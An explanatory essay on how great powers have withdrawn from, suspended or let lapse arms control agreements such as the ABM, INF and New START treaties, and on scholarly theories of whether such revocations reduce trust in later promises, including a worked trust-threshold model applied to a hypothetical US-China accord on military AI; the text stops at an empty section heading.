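# Trust and the durability of arms control agreements between great powers after governments have revoked earlier ones

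## How governments leave arms control agreements, and which they have left

Arms control agreements are promises between governments to limit the weapons they build, test or deploy, or how their armed forces may use them. The United States and the Soviet Union negotiated most of the important ones in the last two decades of the Cold War and just after it. When the Soviet Union dissolved in 1991, Russia took over its obligations. The agreements capped long-range nuclear missiles, banned a class of shorter-range ones, restricted missile defences and limited the number of tanks and aircraft in Europe. By the end of 2026 nearly all of these limits had lapsed, in most cases because a government had openly ended its commitment.

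That history affects any two rivals considering a new agreement. Suppose American and Chinese officials have drafted an accord on how their armed forces may use artificial intelligence, and it would benefit both countries if both complied. The Chinese officials know that the United States withdrew from a nuclear agreement with Iran that China had helped to negotiate, and from several treaties with Russia. The American officials know that China has never accepted a ceiling on the size of its nuclear arsenal, so they have little evidence of whether it would comply with such limits. Each side must decide what to give up in return for a promise that the other's next government could revoke.

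A government's credibility is how likely others think it is to keep a promise. Its reputation is what others believe about its habits based on its past conduct. Credibility can rest on more than reputation, since a government with a poor record may still be believed when keeping the promise clearly suits it. Trust is a belief, strong enough to act on, that the other side would rather keep an agreement than exploit it. Verification is how each side checks whether the other is complying, using methods that range from satellite photographs to inspectors counting warheads at a missile base.

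### The ways an agreement can end

Withdrawal means leaving a treaty by the procedure it provides. The standard example is the United States' withdrawal from the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, the 1972 agreement that barred each superpower from building a nationwide defence against the other's missiles. According to the reference entry *Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty (1972)*, President George W. Bush notified Russia and three other former Soviet republics on 13 December 2001, and the United States left on 13 June 2002.

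A government that suspends a treaty stops carrying out its obligations but remains a party. In December 2007, Russia suspended the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe (CFE), which limited tanks, artillery, aircraft and other heavy weapons between the Atlantic and the Urals. Russia stopped supplying data and receiving inspectors but did not formally leave for another sixteen years.

A government that violates an agreement, unlike one that withdraws, still claims to be bound by it. Around 1980 the Soviet Union began building a large radar near Krasnoyarsk, deep in Siberia, although the ABM Treaty required early-warning radars to be on the edge of national territory and face outward. Soviet officials said for years that the station was for tracking satellites. In October 1989 the foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, admitted that it broke the treaty.

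Some agreements end because their term expires. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, expired on 5 February 2026 without either government withdrawing from it.

Finally, a government can repudiate a political commitment, which is a promise between governments that is not legally binding. One example is the Iran nuclear agreement of 2015, in which Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme and six powers, including China, agreed to sanctions relief. In May 2018 President Donald Trump announced that the United States would stop taking part and restored American sanctions. The agreement had no withdrawal clause, so the United States did not have to give notice under it.

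Withdrawal, suspension and repudiation are all forms of revocation, in which a government openly ends its own commitment. Expiry is not, because the commitment has run to its agreed end. A government may also revoke an agreement in response to an alleged violation, as the United States did when it left the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty in 2019, saying that Russia had violated it, which Russia denied.

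Suspension is the hardest of these to classify because it is public, like withdrawal, but the suspending government remains a party to the treaty and can resume participation whenever it likes. International law allows a state to suspend a treaty after a material breach by another party. The legal basis for suspension is otherwise weak, and the State Department called Russia's 2023 suspension of New START legally invalid.

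### Why treaties contain a way out

A withdrawal clause usually sits near the end of a treaty, among the provisions on ratification and amendment. Article XIV of New START, as reproduced by the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), contains a clause typical of arms control treaties. It lets a party withdraw if it judges that "extraordinary events" connected with what the treaty covers have endangered its "supreme interests". The withdrawing party must send the other a notice describing those events, and the treaty ends three months after the notice arrives. The ABM Treaty had nearly the same wording, but its notice period was six months, according to NTI.

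The withdrawing government decides for itself whether the events were extraordinary and the interests supreme, and no court or third party reviews its decision. When the United States gave notice in 2001 that it would leave the ABM Treaty, it cited the spread of missiles and weapons of mass destruction to hostile states and other groups. Moscow called the decision a mistake but had nowhere to appeal. The clause does require the withdrawing government to state its reasons and to stay bound for some months, which gives the other side time to object, bargain or prepare. A few days after the six-month notice period ended, the United States broke ground on a missile defence site in Alaska that the treaty would have forbidden.

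Negotiators can also omit the test for withdrawal. Three weeks before the ABM withdrawal took effect, Bush and President Vladimir Putin signed the Moscow Treaty on reducing deployed warheads. Under the text that Outlook India printed, either country could leave on three months' written notice without giving a reason.

The legal scholar Laurence Helfer (2005), in *Exiting Treaties*, explains exit clauses as a form of insurance. Governments negotiate without knowing how technology, threats or their own politics will change. If they can leave an agreement that turns out badly, more of them will join, and they may accept deeper limits than they would accept permanently. Once the treaty is in force, however, an easy exit tempts parties to leave whenever compliance becomes inconvenient, and a party that fears its partner may leave has less reason to work at complying itself. Negotiators therefore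 face a trade-off, because a clause that makes leaving very easy encourages self-serving exits, while one that makes it very hard may prevent agreement or leave a government under pressure with no option except to cheat.

States have also left treaties that have no exit clause. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, the 1969 code on how treaties work, a state is presumed not to have the right to withdraw from such a treaty. Helfer lists governments that nonetheless left organisations whose founding treaties had no exit clause, including the Soviet Union and its allies, which quit the World Health Organization around 1950, and Indonesia, which quit the United Nations in 1965. They came back within a few years, and the organisations agreed to treat the gap as a pause in participation.

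Helfer spends much of his article arguing that exit differs from breach, though theorists of international relations tend to call both "defection". A state that withdraws properly has acted lawfully, so its partners cannot bring it before the treaty's tribunal or respond with breaches of their own. It also announces its decision and loses its place in the treaty's meetings and inspection bodies, whereas a state that cheats can stay in both. Helfer asks why any government would withdraw when it could cheat in secret and might never be caught, and he sees the choice as a backhanded sign of respect for the rules.

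Helfer is more divided on reputation. A rare exit that follows the procedure and comes with a plausible explanation should do little harm to a state's reputation for obeying the law. An exit from a broad package of obligations may do more lasting damage than breaching one rule. Arms control treaties between great powers are narrow in subject but very prominent, so it is unclear which of these two cases they fit.

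Helfer also found that between 1945 and 2004 governments made 1,547 withdrawals from multilateral treaties registered with the United Nations and 32,021 ratifications, or roughly one withdrawal for every 21 ratifications. Of the 5,416 multilateral treaties concluded in that period, 191 (3.5 per cent) had lost at least one member. The share was higher among older treaties, at 14 per cent of those concluded between 1945 and 1949. Since 1975 there had been about one withdrawal from a multilateral treaty every ten days.

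These figures show that exit is not a freak event, but they are a poor guide to whether the next arms control agreement will last. Helfer left out bilateral treaties, partly because the records were less reliable and partly because one party's exit from a two-party treaty ends it for both. The ABM Treaty, the INF Treaty and New START were all negotiated bilaterally. The count also gives a government's exit from an obsolete labour convention the same weight as a nuclear power's exit from a weapons treaty. Great-power arms control has too few cases for a meaningful rate, so it is more useful to look at them one by one.

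### The agreements that great powers have left

| Agreement | What it covered | How it ended, or who left | Was China a party? |
|---|---|---|---|
| ABM Treaty (1972) | Defences against long-range missiles | United States: notice December 2001, exit June 2002 | No |
| Iran nuclear agreement (2015) | Iran's nuclear programme, in exchange for sanctions relief | United States: repudiation May 2018 | Yes |
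| INF Treaty (1987) | Ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km | United States and Russia: suspension early 2019; end of treaty on American withdrawal, August 2019 | No |
| Open Skies Treaty (1992) | Unarmed observation flights over members' territory | United States: notice May 2020, exit November 2020. Russia: notice June 2021, exit December 2021 | No |
| CFE Treaty (1990) | Tanks, artillery, aircraft and other heavy weapons in Europe | Russia: suspension December 2007, exit November 2023 | No |
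| New START (2010) | Long-range nuclear missiles, bombers and their warheads | Russia: suspension February 2023. Expiry February 2026 | No |

The United States made the first formal move in four of these cases and Russia in two. If the American account of the INF Treaty is right, this count is unfair to the United States, because Russia had broken the treaty years before the United States left it. The count also does not reflect how much each exit mattered.

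One departure often led to another. Russia followed the United States out of Open Skies within about thirteen months. When Russia completed its exit from the CFE Treaty in 2023, the United States and its NATO allies suspended their own participation. Open Skies survives among its remaining members, which a two-party treaty cannot do, but it no longer includes the two countries whose territory the others most wanted observed.

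A list of exits makes governments look unreliable because it leaves out the treaties they have stayed in. The United States, Russia and China all remain in the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) and the convention banning chemical weapons, and no great power has withdrawn from the 1967 treaty that bans nuclear weapons from orbit. The table also omits some smaller revocations. In November 2023, for example, Russia revoked its ratification of the treaty banning nuclear tests, which the United States and China had signed but never ratified.

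The last column matters most for an accord between Washington and Beijing. China was a party to only one of the six agreements, and the United States left that one. China had no part in the treaties that limited American and Russian forces. Chinese analysts can therefore study a substantial American record, though all of it is open to argument, while American analysts have very little evidence of whether China keeps or abandons treaty limits on major weapons under pressure.

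### The end of New START

New START was the last of the treaties in the table to end, and it ended gradually, in several of the ways described above. Presidents Barack Obama and Dmitry Medvedev signed it in Prague in April 2010, and it entered into force on 5 February 2011 for a term of ten years. The Congressional Research Service's *The New START Treaty* (2017) explains that the parties had seven years to reduce their forces to the limits.

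The treaty limited each country to 700 deployed long-range missiles and heavy bombers, carrying no more than 1,550 warheads in total. It also limited each to 800 launchers and bombers, including those not in service. It did not cover warheads in storage or smaller, shorter-range "tactical" nuclear weapons, of which Russia has many more than the United States.

The two sides verified the numbers through an elaborate system of checks. They kept a shared database of their forces and notified each other of changes. Each missile and bomber had its own identifier. According to the Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance*, Russia had to tell the United States 48 hours before a new solid-fuelled missile left its factory at Votkinsk. Neither side was allowed to interfere with the other's satellites or hide weapons from them. Each could also make 18 short-notice inspections a year. Ten were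 at working missile, submarine and air bases, where inspectors compared the declared number of warheads with what they found. The other eight were at former sites or places holding weapons out of service, where inspectors confirmed that equipment had been converted or destroyed as declared.

Inspections were the first part of New START to stop. The United States and Russia paused them in March 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed them. In February 2021, the two governments used the treaty's one extension option to keep it in force for five more years. In August 2022, with the war in Ukraine under way and Western sanctions in force, Russia barred American inspectors from its bases, arguing that travel restrictions gave the United States an unfair advantage. The State Department declared Russia in violation of its inspection duties in January 2023.

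Putin announced the suspension the next month. The Ministry of Foreign Affairs of Russia (2026) later attributed the decision in part to the "unsatisfactory state of affairs" in carrying out some of the treaty's provisions. Russia still promised to stay within the three ceilings. The United States made a similar promise but stopped sending Russia its own data and notifications. The limits had been verified by inspection, but now they depended on each side's promise, which satellites could help check.

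The news site The Pulse of NH's *US-Russia nuclear arms treaty expires as Trump looks to include China* reports that the United States never accused Russia of exceeding the treaty's limits. However, the American compliance report for 2024, which the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath* quotes, raised a suspicion short of an accusation: Russia "may have exceeded the deployed warhead limit by a small number" for parts of that year. Without inspections, the United States could not settle the question, because satellites can count silos and submarines but cannot see how many warheads are on a missile.

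The treaty allowed only one extension, so a second was legally impossible. On 22 September 2025 Putin proposed that both countries informally observe the ceilings for one year after the treaty expired, without verification. Trump told a reporter that this sounded like a good idea, but according to the Russian foreign ministry, no formal answer followed. Liang (2026), in *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty*, describes a last attempt in Abu Dhabi, where representatives of the two sides reportedly discussed a six-month informal understanding while they opened talks on a new agreement. The Kremlin's spokesman confirmed the discussions, but American officials did not. The treaty expired on 5 February 2026.

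Trump called the same day for a "new, improved, and modernized Treaty". In Geneva on 6 February, Under Secretary of State Thomas DiNanno set out the American complaint that New START had left out Russia's tactical weapons and China's growing arsenal. He added that the United States had nuclear capacity in reserve and could deploy it if the president ordered it to. Russia has such a reserve too. Rose Gottemoeller, the chief American negotiator of New START, warned the Senate that if the United States began adding warheads to its missiles, Russia might do so faster.

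On 11 February the Russian foreign minister, Sergey Lavrov, told parliament that Russia was still observing the old ceilings and would continue "only as long as the United States does not exceed" them. This pledge is weaker than the treaty in nearly every respect. It has no term or notice period and gives the United States no right to inspect Russian forces. It also depends on Russia's judgement of whether the United States is within the ceilings, which Russia is less able to make than before because it has no inspectors of its own there.

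### China and the talks of late 2026

The US government wanted to bring China into any successor treaty even before the last one expired, and a first attempt failed in 2020. China has consistently refused. Its ambassador for disarmament, Shen Jian, said on 6 February 2026 that China would not join nuclear disarmament negotiations "at this stage", and that the countries with the largest arsenals should cut first. The Star's *US unlikely to convince China to join new nuclear arms control agreement* quotes the Chinese foreign ministry's spokesman as saying it was "neither fair nor reasonable" to ask China to take part. In the same article, Thomas Countryman, who chairs the board of the Arms Control Association, doubted that any of the three governments was trying very hard. He said the Trump administration had talked about a three-way pact but seemed to have taken no concrete step towards one.

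On 19 November 2026 President Xi Jinping received Trump and Putin together in Shenzhen. Their joint declaration committed the three countries to a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and preventing proliferation, and repeated that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought". All three governments had already endorsed those words in January 2022, a few weeks before Russia invaded Ukraine. The declaration contained no limits on weapons, no steps towards such limits and no timetable. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) reports that Putin said the declaration would not force countries to comply.

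The Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) points out that Xi's published remarks left out China's usual demand for deep American and Russian cuts before it would negotiate. This may be a sign of movement, but an omission is weak evidence. That same morning Trump had told Fox News that China, when asked to stop building, wanted to know whether the United States would give up 2,000 weapons, which sounds like the same demand with a specific number. China and the United States last held formal talks on nuclear arms in November 2023, and Beijing declined a second round in protest at American arms sales to Taiwan.

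The Moscow newspaper Kommersant's *Рябков* (2026) reports that the day after the summit, Russia's deputy foreign minister, Sergei Ryabkov, saw no grounds for saying that formal talks would begin, either with the United States alone or with China as well. He did allow that the leaders' meeting might bring a detailed discussion closer.

Perry World House (2026), a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, doubts that the superpower model of treaties can be adapted to three nuclear peers. It sees more room for smaller cooperative measures on the links between artificial intelligence and nuclear weapons, but concedes that commitment problems and domestic politics would affect those negotiations too.

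On 5 December Lavrov went further than Ryabkov. Asked at a forum in Doha whether Russia wanted to return to the lapsed agreements, including New START, Lavrov doubted that it would be useful. The reasons in Kommersant's *Лавров усомнился в пользе возврата к прежним ядерным договорённостям с США* (2026) mostly concern the present balance of forces. France is offering nuclear protection to other European states, and Lavrov argued that if China's arsenal is to count, so must those of America's allies Britain and France. According to Govorit Moskva's *Лавров усомнился в пользе двусторонних переговоров РФ и США по ядерной тематике*, Lavrov also said that Moscow had been voicing concern ever since the United States began to leave agreements, which it had done under different administrations.

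## The view that revoking agreements makes later promises less credible

When Lavrov complained in Doha that the United States had been leaving agreements under different administrations, he was also giving a reason to be cautious about the next agreement. A government that has often ended its commitments may well do so again, so others should concede less in return for its signature. Scholars of international relations have developed this inference in some detail, but most were writing about military threats, trade law or alliances, and only part of their reasoning applies easily to arms control.

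### From threats to promises

The American economist Thomas Schelling gave the classic statement of this idea in *The Art of Commitment* (1966), which considered how the United States could convince Soviet leaders that it would fight for places far from home. He argued that a government's threats depend on one another. If the United States gave way in Berlin, Soviet leaders would stop believing what it said about other places, so it had to stand firm there. Schelling used a deliberately absurd example in which the United States let the Soviet Union take California, then attacked when Soviet forces reached for Texas. The Soviets "could sue for breach of promise", he wrote, because by giving up California the Americans had virtually told them they could have Texas.

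On this view, the adversary's beliefs matter most. Schelling thought it would be bad if Europeans or Latin Americans came to see the United States as cowardly, and far worse if Soviet or Chinese leaders did. A government also can't decide alone which of its commitments are linked. The United States did not use force to stop the building of the Berlin Wall, but its claims about East Berlin had led people to expect some action, and the US government had to argue afterwards that it had lost nothing that was rightfully its. Similarly, American officials can say that leaving a treaty with Russia has no bearing on a promise to China, but if Chinese officials connect the two, American negotiators will have to deal with that.

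An arms control agreement is a promise to hold back, so it is closer to what Schelling called an assurance than to a threat. A gunman who says "one more step and I shoot" must also convince the other person that he won't shoot if they stop. Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro, in *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances* (2021), quote Schelling's remark that such assurances are hard to make believable in advance, except through a long record of keeping them. They add that a stronger state has more need of a good record, because the power that helps it carry out threats also makes it easier to go back on a promise of restraint.

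Cebul and colleagues tested this by asking a nationally representative sample of Americans about an imaginary dispute with China, varying China's power and its past restraint. Respondents found China's assurances more credible when it had shown restraint before, and less credible when it was more powerful. Members of the public judging an invented crisis may reason differently from officials, who have intelligence reports and lawyers. Cebul and colleagues also mention Libya. Before dismantling a nascent nuclear programme, its leader, Muammar Gaddafi, repeatedly sought American assurances that the United States would not try to overthrow his government. The United States intervened militarily against that government in 2011, arguably breaking its word.

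### What a breach tells other governments

In *Reputation and International Law*, the legal scholar Andrew Guzman (2006) assumes that states care only about their own interests and asks why they would obey a treaty. In Guzman's later work, as Thompson summarises it, states comply because they fear that others will stop cooperating or will punish them, and because a good reputation helps them find partners in future. Other governments make larger concessions in return for a promise they believe, so a government that keeps an inconvenient promise can expect better terms later. A government that expects to negotiate often has more reason to keep such promises.

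Observers learn how reliable a government is from only some of the promises it keeps or breaks. If Iceland and Lesotho signed a treaty not to invade each other, Guzman points out, neither would earn any credit for complying. Likewise, nobody would think worse of a government that failed to carry out an environmental treaty because a civil war had made parts of the country unsafe for its inspectors. In Guzman's account, observers expect a government with a good reputation to comply as long as the burden of complying is below some level X, and a government with a bad reputation to comply only up to a lower level, Y. Both kinds comply below Y and defect above X, so a government's choice shows which kind it is only when the burden falls between the two levels. Even then, observers change their minds only if the choice surprises them.

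This helps explain why people disagree about what the American exits prove. Those who accept the American account of the INF Treaty think Russia was already cheating and most governments would have left, so the withdrawal does little to change their view of American reliability. Those who believe Russia's denial think the United States left a treaty its partner was keeping, which gives them good reason to doubt its later promises.

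Guzman is writing about violations of law, but several of the American exits followed the withdrawal procedures in the treaties, and Helfer argued that such exits need not do much harm to a state's reputation for lawfulness. The reputational argument still holds, but it has to cover durability as well as lawfulness. A negotiator who is giving up a weapons programme for twenty years wants to know whether the other side's limits will still be in force in year fifteen, and a partner that always observes its notice periods may be no better in this respect than one that cheats.

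Guzman argues that reputation gives governments some reason to comply with agreements, but he does not claim that it usually determines whether they do. Other considerations can outweigh it, which he thinks happens more often in national security than in trade. Governments also have reputations for qualities other than reliability, and one that leaves a treaty may look less reliable and, to some of the same observers, tougher.

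### The trust threshold

The political scientist Andrew Kydd turned the argument about trust into a mathematical model in *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation* (2000) and developed it in later work. He treats trust as the probability one government assigns to the other being benign. As Yoder and Haynes (2020) describe the model in *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma*, a benign government likes mutual cooperation best, whereas a hostile one would most like to cheat while the other side cooperates. Each government knows its own type but has to guess the other's.

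A simplified version with a single round is enough to show how much trust an agreement needs. Suppose government A is benign and is considering an accord on military AI with government B. The invented numbers below show how much A values each outcome.

| | B keeps the accord | B breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| A keeps the accord | R = 4 | S = 0 |
| A breaks it | T = 3 | P = 2 |

R is larger than T because A prefers mutual restraint to gaining an advantage over B. P is larger than S because, if B is going to break the accord, A would rather not be the only one holding back.

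Let p be the probability that B keeps the accord. If A keeps it, A can expect pR + (1 − p)S. If A breaks it, A can expect pT + (1 − p)P. Keeping is at least as good as breaking when

p(R − T) ≥ (1 − p)(P − S).

The left side is what A stands to lose by breaking an accord that B would have kept, and the right side is what A stands to lose by keeping one that B breaks, each multiplied by its probability. Solving for p gives the trust threshold, the lowest probability at which signing is still worthwhile:

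p ≥ (P − S) / ((R − T) + (P − S)).

With the numbers in the table, this is 2 / (1 + 2), or about 0.67, so A should sign only if it thinks B is at least two-thirds likely to keep its word.

The threshold rises with the harm that exploitation would cause. In the payoffs that Yoder and Haynes use to illustrate Kydd's model, a benign government loses as much by trusting wrongly as by distrusting wrongly, and the same formula gives a threshold of one half. If trusting wrongly were nine times as harmful as distrusting wrongly, A would have to be 90 per cent sure that B was trustworthy. Governments tend to fear the worst about a rival's weapons, so moderate trust may be too little for an arms control agreement. Verification can lower the threshold by limiting what a cheater gains.

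Suppose that B revokes an earlier agreement. Beforehand, A put the probability that B was reliable at 0.70, just above the threshold. A also believes that reliable governments revoke such agreements with probability 0.2, since even they sometimes face unforeseen circumstances, and that unreliable ones do so with probability 0.6. The probability that B is reliable and revokes is 0.70 × 0.2 = 0.14, and the probability that B is unreliable and revokes is 0.30 × 0.6 = 0.18. By Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence, A's probability that B is reliable falls to 0.14 / (0.14 + 0.18), or about 0.44. This is below the threshold, so A should no longer sign the new accord, even though its terms have not changed.

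This simplified calculation treats a reliable government as certain to keep the new accord and an unreliable one as certain to break it. If A instead expects each kind to revoke the new accord at the same rate as the old one, B's revocation of the old accord lowers the probability that B will keep the new one from 0.68 to 0.575. This drop is smaller, but the probability still falls below the threshold.

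With these numbers, A also loses trust faster than it regains it. Each revocation divides the odds that B is reliable by three, while each agreement B keeps doubles them. B would have to keep two more agreements to bring A's belief back above the threshold, to 0.76, and it may not get the chance if A refuses to sign any.

Guzman's point about expected breaches is consistent with this calculation. If a treaty has become so obsolete that reliable governments are as likely to revoke it as unreliable ones, revoking it leaves A's belief at 0.70.

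A must also consider whether B trusts it, because even a benign B may break the accord to protect itself if it doubts A. American officials therefore have their own reason to worry about American revocations. If these have made Chinese officials less willing to rely on the United States, China is more likely to hedge against a new accord, even if it would prefer one that both sides kept.

### What the model leaves out

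Governments seldom face such a choice only once. The United States and China expect to deal with each other for decades, and in a long relationship a government may keep a promise it would like to break because it fears retaliation or wants the next deal. A could then reasonably sign an accord with B without trusting it in Kydd's sense, because B would probably keep the accord even though B was probably not benign.

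The payoffs are also fixed, whereas negotiators often worry that they will change. A government might sign an accord on military AI sincerely and find five years later that a new system has made cheating far more valuable. A record of keeping agreements offers limited protection against this commitment problem. Past conduct may still help each government estimate the other's payoffs, which it cannot observe directly. Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo, in *Revisiting Reputation*, object to treating reputation and interests as competing explanations, because observers use a government's past actions to judge its interests.

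The division into two types is also crude. A government may keep only the agreements it negotiated itself, or only those it has with allies. Applying Bayes' rule to each American exit as separate evidence would be a mistake too, because three of the four exits in the table of lost agreements came under one president, between May 2018 and November 2020, and may have had the same cause. An observer should also count the treaties that a government has stayed in.

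Kydd is more hopeful about repairing trust than the arithmetic above might suggest, because a government can send a costly signal, meaning a cooperative step that an untrustworthy government would be unwilling to take. Yoder and Haynes explain how this works when two governments deal with each other twice. The first agreement must be important enough that a hostile government would rather cheat immediately than wait for a bigger opportunity, but minor enough that a benign government will risk being cheated. Both kinds of government lose the same amount if the other side cheats, but only a hostile one gives up a gain by cooperating. A benign government is therefore always willing to risk slightly more than a hostile one, so in theory a suitable first agreement exists however low trust has fallen.

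Yoder and Haynes tested this in a laboratory with 321 participants, nearly all undergraduates, who played for small sums of money. The payments on offer gave each player a benign or hostile role. Players knew their own role, but only the odds that the other player was benign. They then chose twice whether to cooperate, with first-round stakes ranging from a fifth to double those of the second round.

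The signals worked roughly as Kydd had predicted. Benign players made fewer than 60 per cent of the cooperative moves at the lowest first-round stakes, so a cooperative move there was weak evidence that a player was benign. Their share rose to nearly 85 per cent at the highest stakes. Pairs of benign players were most likely to end up cooperating when the first-round stakes were in between.

Low initial trust, however, reduced cooperation more than it should have. When each player had only a one-in-three chance of being benign, between 60 and 80 per cent of benign pairs failed to cooperate in the second round, even at the moderate stakes where signals should have worked best. Students playing for a dollar differ greatly from governments bargaining over weapons, but Yoder and Haynes deliberately chose conditions that favoured cooperation. The shortfall therefore suggests that a government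 that has lost trust may need more than one well-chosen gesture to recover it.

### How far the damage spreads

The reputational view implies that revoking an agreement damages a government's credibility with other partners and on other subjects, because anyone who hears about the revocation can draw the same conclusion about that government as its treaty partner. China did not belong to the ABM Treaty, but Chinese officials knew as well as Russian ones that the United States had left it. If they concluded that American commitments in general do not last, they should doubt a trade deal or a climate agreement as much as an arms control treaty.

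In *Reputation and Interstate Conflict* (2007), Crescenzi found evidence that states learn from how others treat third parties. In data on pairs of states from 1817 to 2000, a state's record of hostility toward third parties was significantly related to whether the pair came into conflict. In *Reliability, Reputation, and Alliance Formation* (2012), Crescenzi and three colleagues studied alliances over almost the same period and found that states with a record of upholding their agreements were more likely to join later alliances.

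Both results concern relationships unlike a treaty between rivals, partly because allies usually want each other to be strong. *International reputation and alliance portfolios* also notes that states continue to form alliances with partners they know to be unreliable, so a poor record does not rule out new alliances.

Guzman leaves open how far a reputation spreads from one subject to another. The United States, for example, might be known as reliable on trade and unreliable on the environment. He finds a complete separation implausible, but allows that reputations might also differ between pairs of countries or attach to a particular regime within a country. If states did have a separate reputation for arms control, a good record in trade would not make up for withdrawing from a missile treaty, and each withdrawal would count for more because the reputation would rest on fewer actions.

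Schmidt, in *Damaged Relations*, offers a rival account in which withdrawing from a treaty damages the leaver's relations with the remaining members. Withdrawal is public, so if states were simply revising their beliefs about the leaver's reliability, as the reputational view holds, members and outsiders should react alike. Schmidt argues that states instead learn mainly from direct experience. The remaining members have spent time and effort on the treaty, and they see the exit as a rejection of shared obligations. They often defend the treaty in public, which draws them further into the quarrel. They also suffer the material harm, which is most direct in security and economic agreements, where a state that keeps complying can be left exposed.

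The reactions to the American exit from the Iran agreement illustrate the difference. According to Schmidt, the other parties expressed disappointment and confirmed their own commitment, and Iran's president said that the United States had destroyed mutual trust. Japan, which was not a party, said only that it would be discouraging if the exit made the agreement hard to continue. Australia's prime minister, Malcolm Turnbull, regretted the decision but remarked that Trump had long promised it. Turnbull's remark fits Schmidt's theory and Guzman's equally well, because Australia was not a party to the agreement and because observers learn little from an exit that everyone expects.

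Schmidt acknowledges that the two accounts can both be partly right. Outsiders might learn something from an exit, and members might learn much more. Crescenzi and colleagues partly answer the difficulty about public information by arguing that states draw inferences mainly from how a government has treated states whose foreign policies resemble their own. Schmidt's data on multilateral treaties favour the idea that an exit damages a government's credibility only among the treaty's members, but the main American-Russian nuclear treaties were bilateral, and Schmidt says only that the theory could apply to such cases.

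This difference matters greatly for an agreement between the United States and China. If reputation spreads as Schelling and Crescenzi suppose, Chinese officials should trust the United States less because it withdrew from the ABM, INF and Open Skies treaties, even though China lost no treaty rights as a result. If Schmidt is right, the US withdrawal from the Iran agreement should affect their trust most, because China was a party to it.

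## The view that present interests, not past conduct, decide whether agreements last

Guzman and Schmidt disagree about who learns from a broken agreement, but both assume that governments consider past conduct when they decide whom to believe. Other scholars doubt this. In their view, Chinese officials weighing an accord on military AI would ask what the United States stood to gain by keeping it or by leaving, and would give little weight to the American exits from the ABM and Open Skies treaties. If so, a government's record of keeping or revoking agreements has little effect on whether others trust it.

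### How leaders judge their rivals

The best-known evidence comes from crises. In *What causes credibility?* (2001), the political scientist Daryl Press used American and British archives to study the confrontations over Berlin and Cuba between 1958 and 1962. He found that Soviet credibility grew during those years, even though the Soviet Union repeatedly made threats and then backed down. This is what one would expect if Western officials were watching Soviet power and interests. If they had been judging by past conduct, they should have taken each new threat less seriously than the last. The same officials worried constantly about their own countries' reputations, although they were not judging Moscow by its record.

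Press (2004), in *The Credibility of Power*, reached a similar conclusion about the 1930s. German leaders believed British and French threats while the military balance favoured the Allies and dismissed them once it had shifted towards Germany. They did not consider whether Britain and France had kept earlier commitments. Press limits the claim, however, saying that power and interests drive a country's credibility "at least during crises" (quoted in Marquez, 2014, *Daryl Press in “The Atlantic”*).

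Leaders may also misjudge what others are learning about them. When North Korea invaded the South in 1950, the American secretary of state, Dean Acheson, was certain that his country's credibility was at stake. The political scientist Jonathan Mercer studied that war and the crises before the First World War and found that such worries were often mistaken (quoted in Appel 2013, *America’s Reputation Isn’t On The Line*). According to *The Cult of “Credibility”* in The American Conservative, the French were anxious about Korea, but because they feared that American resolve would start a major war over territory of little strategic value. Joshua Byun of Boston College has since used survey data to argue that a country can be credible without a reputation for resolve. The Cato Institute lists the American withdrawal from Afghanistan in 2021 among the cases discussed in its interview with him.

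All of this work is about threats to fight, but the reasoning applies well enough to promises of restraint. A promise not to build a weapon is believable if the weapon is of little use, or if the other side would quickly build its own. The evidence applies less well because it comes from crises, when officials have a few days to decide and naturally look at the forces in the field. Officials negotiating a long treaty have months or years, and they can predict little about its later years from today's military balance.

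### Character and circumstance

Mercer has a psychological explanation for why a poor record may do little harm. A reputation is a judgement about character, and people do not always explain behaviour by character. Mercer (2005), in *Rationality and Psychology in International Politics*, gives the example of a burning building. Observers learn little about the people who run out, because almost anyone would run, but they learn more about someone who stays inside.

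In his earlier book, *Reputation and International Politics*, Mercer argues that observers attribute a country's behaviour to its character or its circumstances depending on who acted and whether they liked the result. They are pleased when an adversary backs down and attribute it to circumstances, but when it stands firm they attribute that to character. They also blame an ally's disappointing behaviour on its character, but give it no lasting credit for loyalty. A country that backs down should therefore not come to look weak to its adversaries, and Mercer concludes that a nation's reputation is not worth fighting for.

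Mercer's theory is less comforting when extended from threats to treaties. When a rival leaves a treaty, the withdrawal is unwelcome to governments that wanted the treaty to last. By Mercer's logic, they should attribute the withdrawal to the rival's character and the rival's years of compliance to circumstances. A government could then get a bad reputation among its rivals much more easily than a good one.

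Mercer also raises an objection that applies to trust calculations like Kydd's. Bayes' rule works well when the evidence has only one reading, as when someone draws a red poker chip from a bag. But most evidence in international politics is ambiguous, and people interpret it according to what they already believe. An official who distrusts the United States will see an American withdrawal as bad faith, while one who trusts it will look for what provoked the withdrawal, and both can end up more convinced of their original view.

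### Separate reputations for separate subjects

Guzman left open how far a reputation spreads from one subject to another. Downs and Jones give a more exact answer in *Reputation, Compliance, and International Law* (2002). They note that the burden of complying with an agreement rises and falls, and that a government that defects has shown that the burden became too heavy for it on that occasion. Other governments then have reason to doubt another of its agreements only if the burden of complying with that agreement comes from the same or similar sources and the defector values it no more than the one it broke. Few agreements meet both conditions for any given defection, so all but the newest states have several reputations at once.

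Suppose a government leaves a fishing treaty because fuel prices have ruined its fleet. Its partners in a shipping agreement might worry, since fuel prices affect shipping too, but its partners in an extradition treaty have no reason to. Even the shipping partners need not worry if the government depends on shipping far more than on fishing.

These conditions would protect American trade promises from the effects of the ABM withdrawal, but they would do less for an accord on military AI. The first condition probably holds for an AI accord, because the new threats and new technology that lay behind the withdrawal are also the most obvious things that would make an AI accord more burdensome. The second depends on how much Washington values the accord, which Chinese officials would have to guess.

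### When a bargain stops paying

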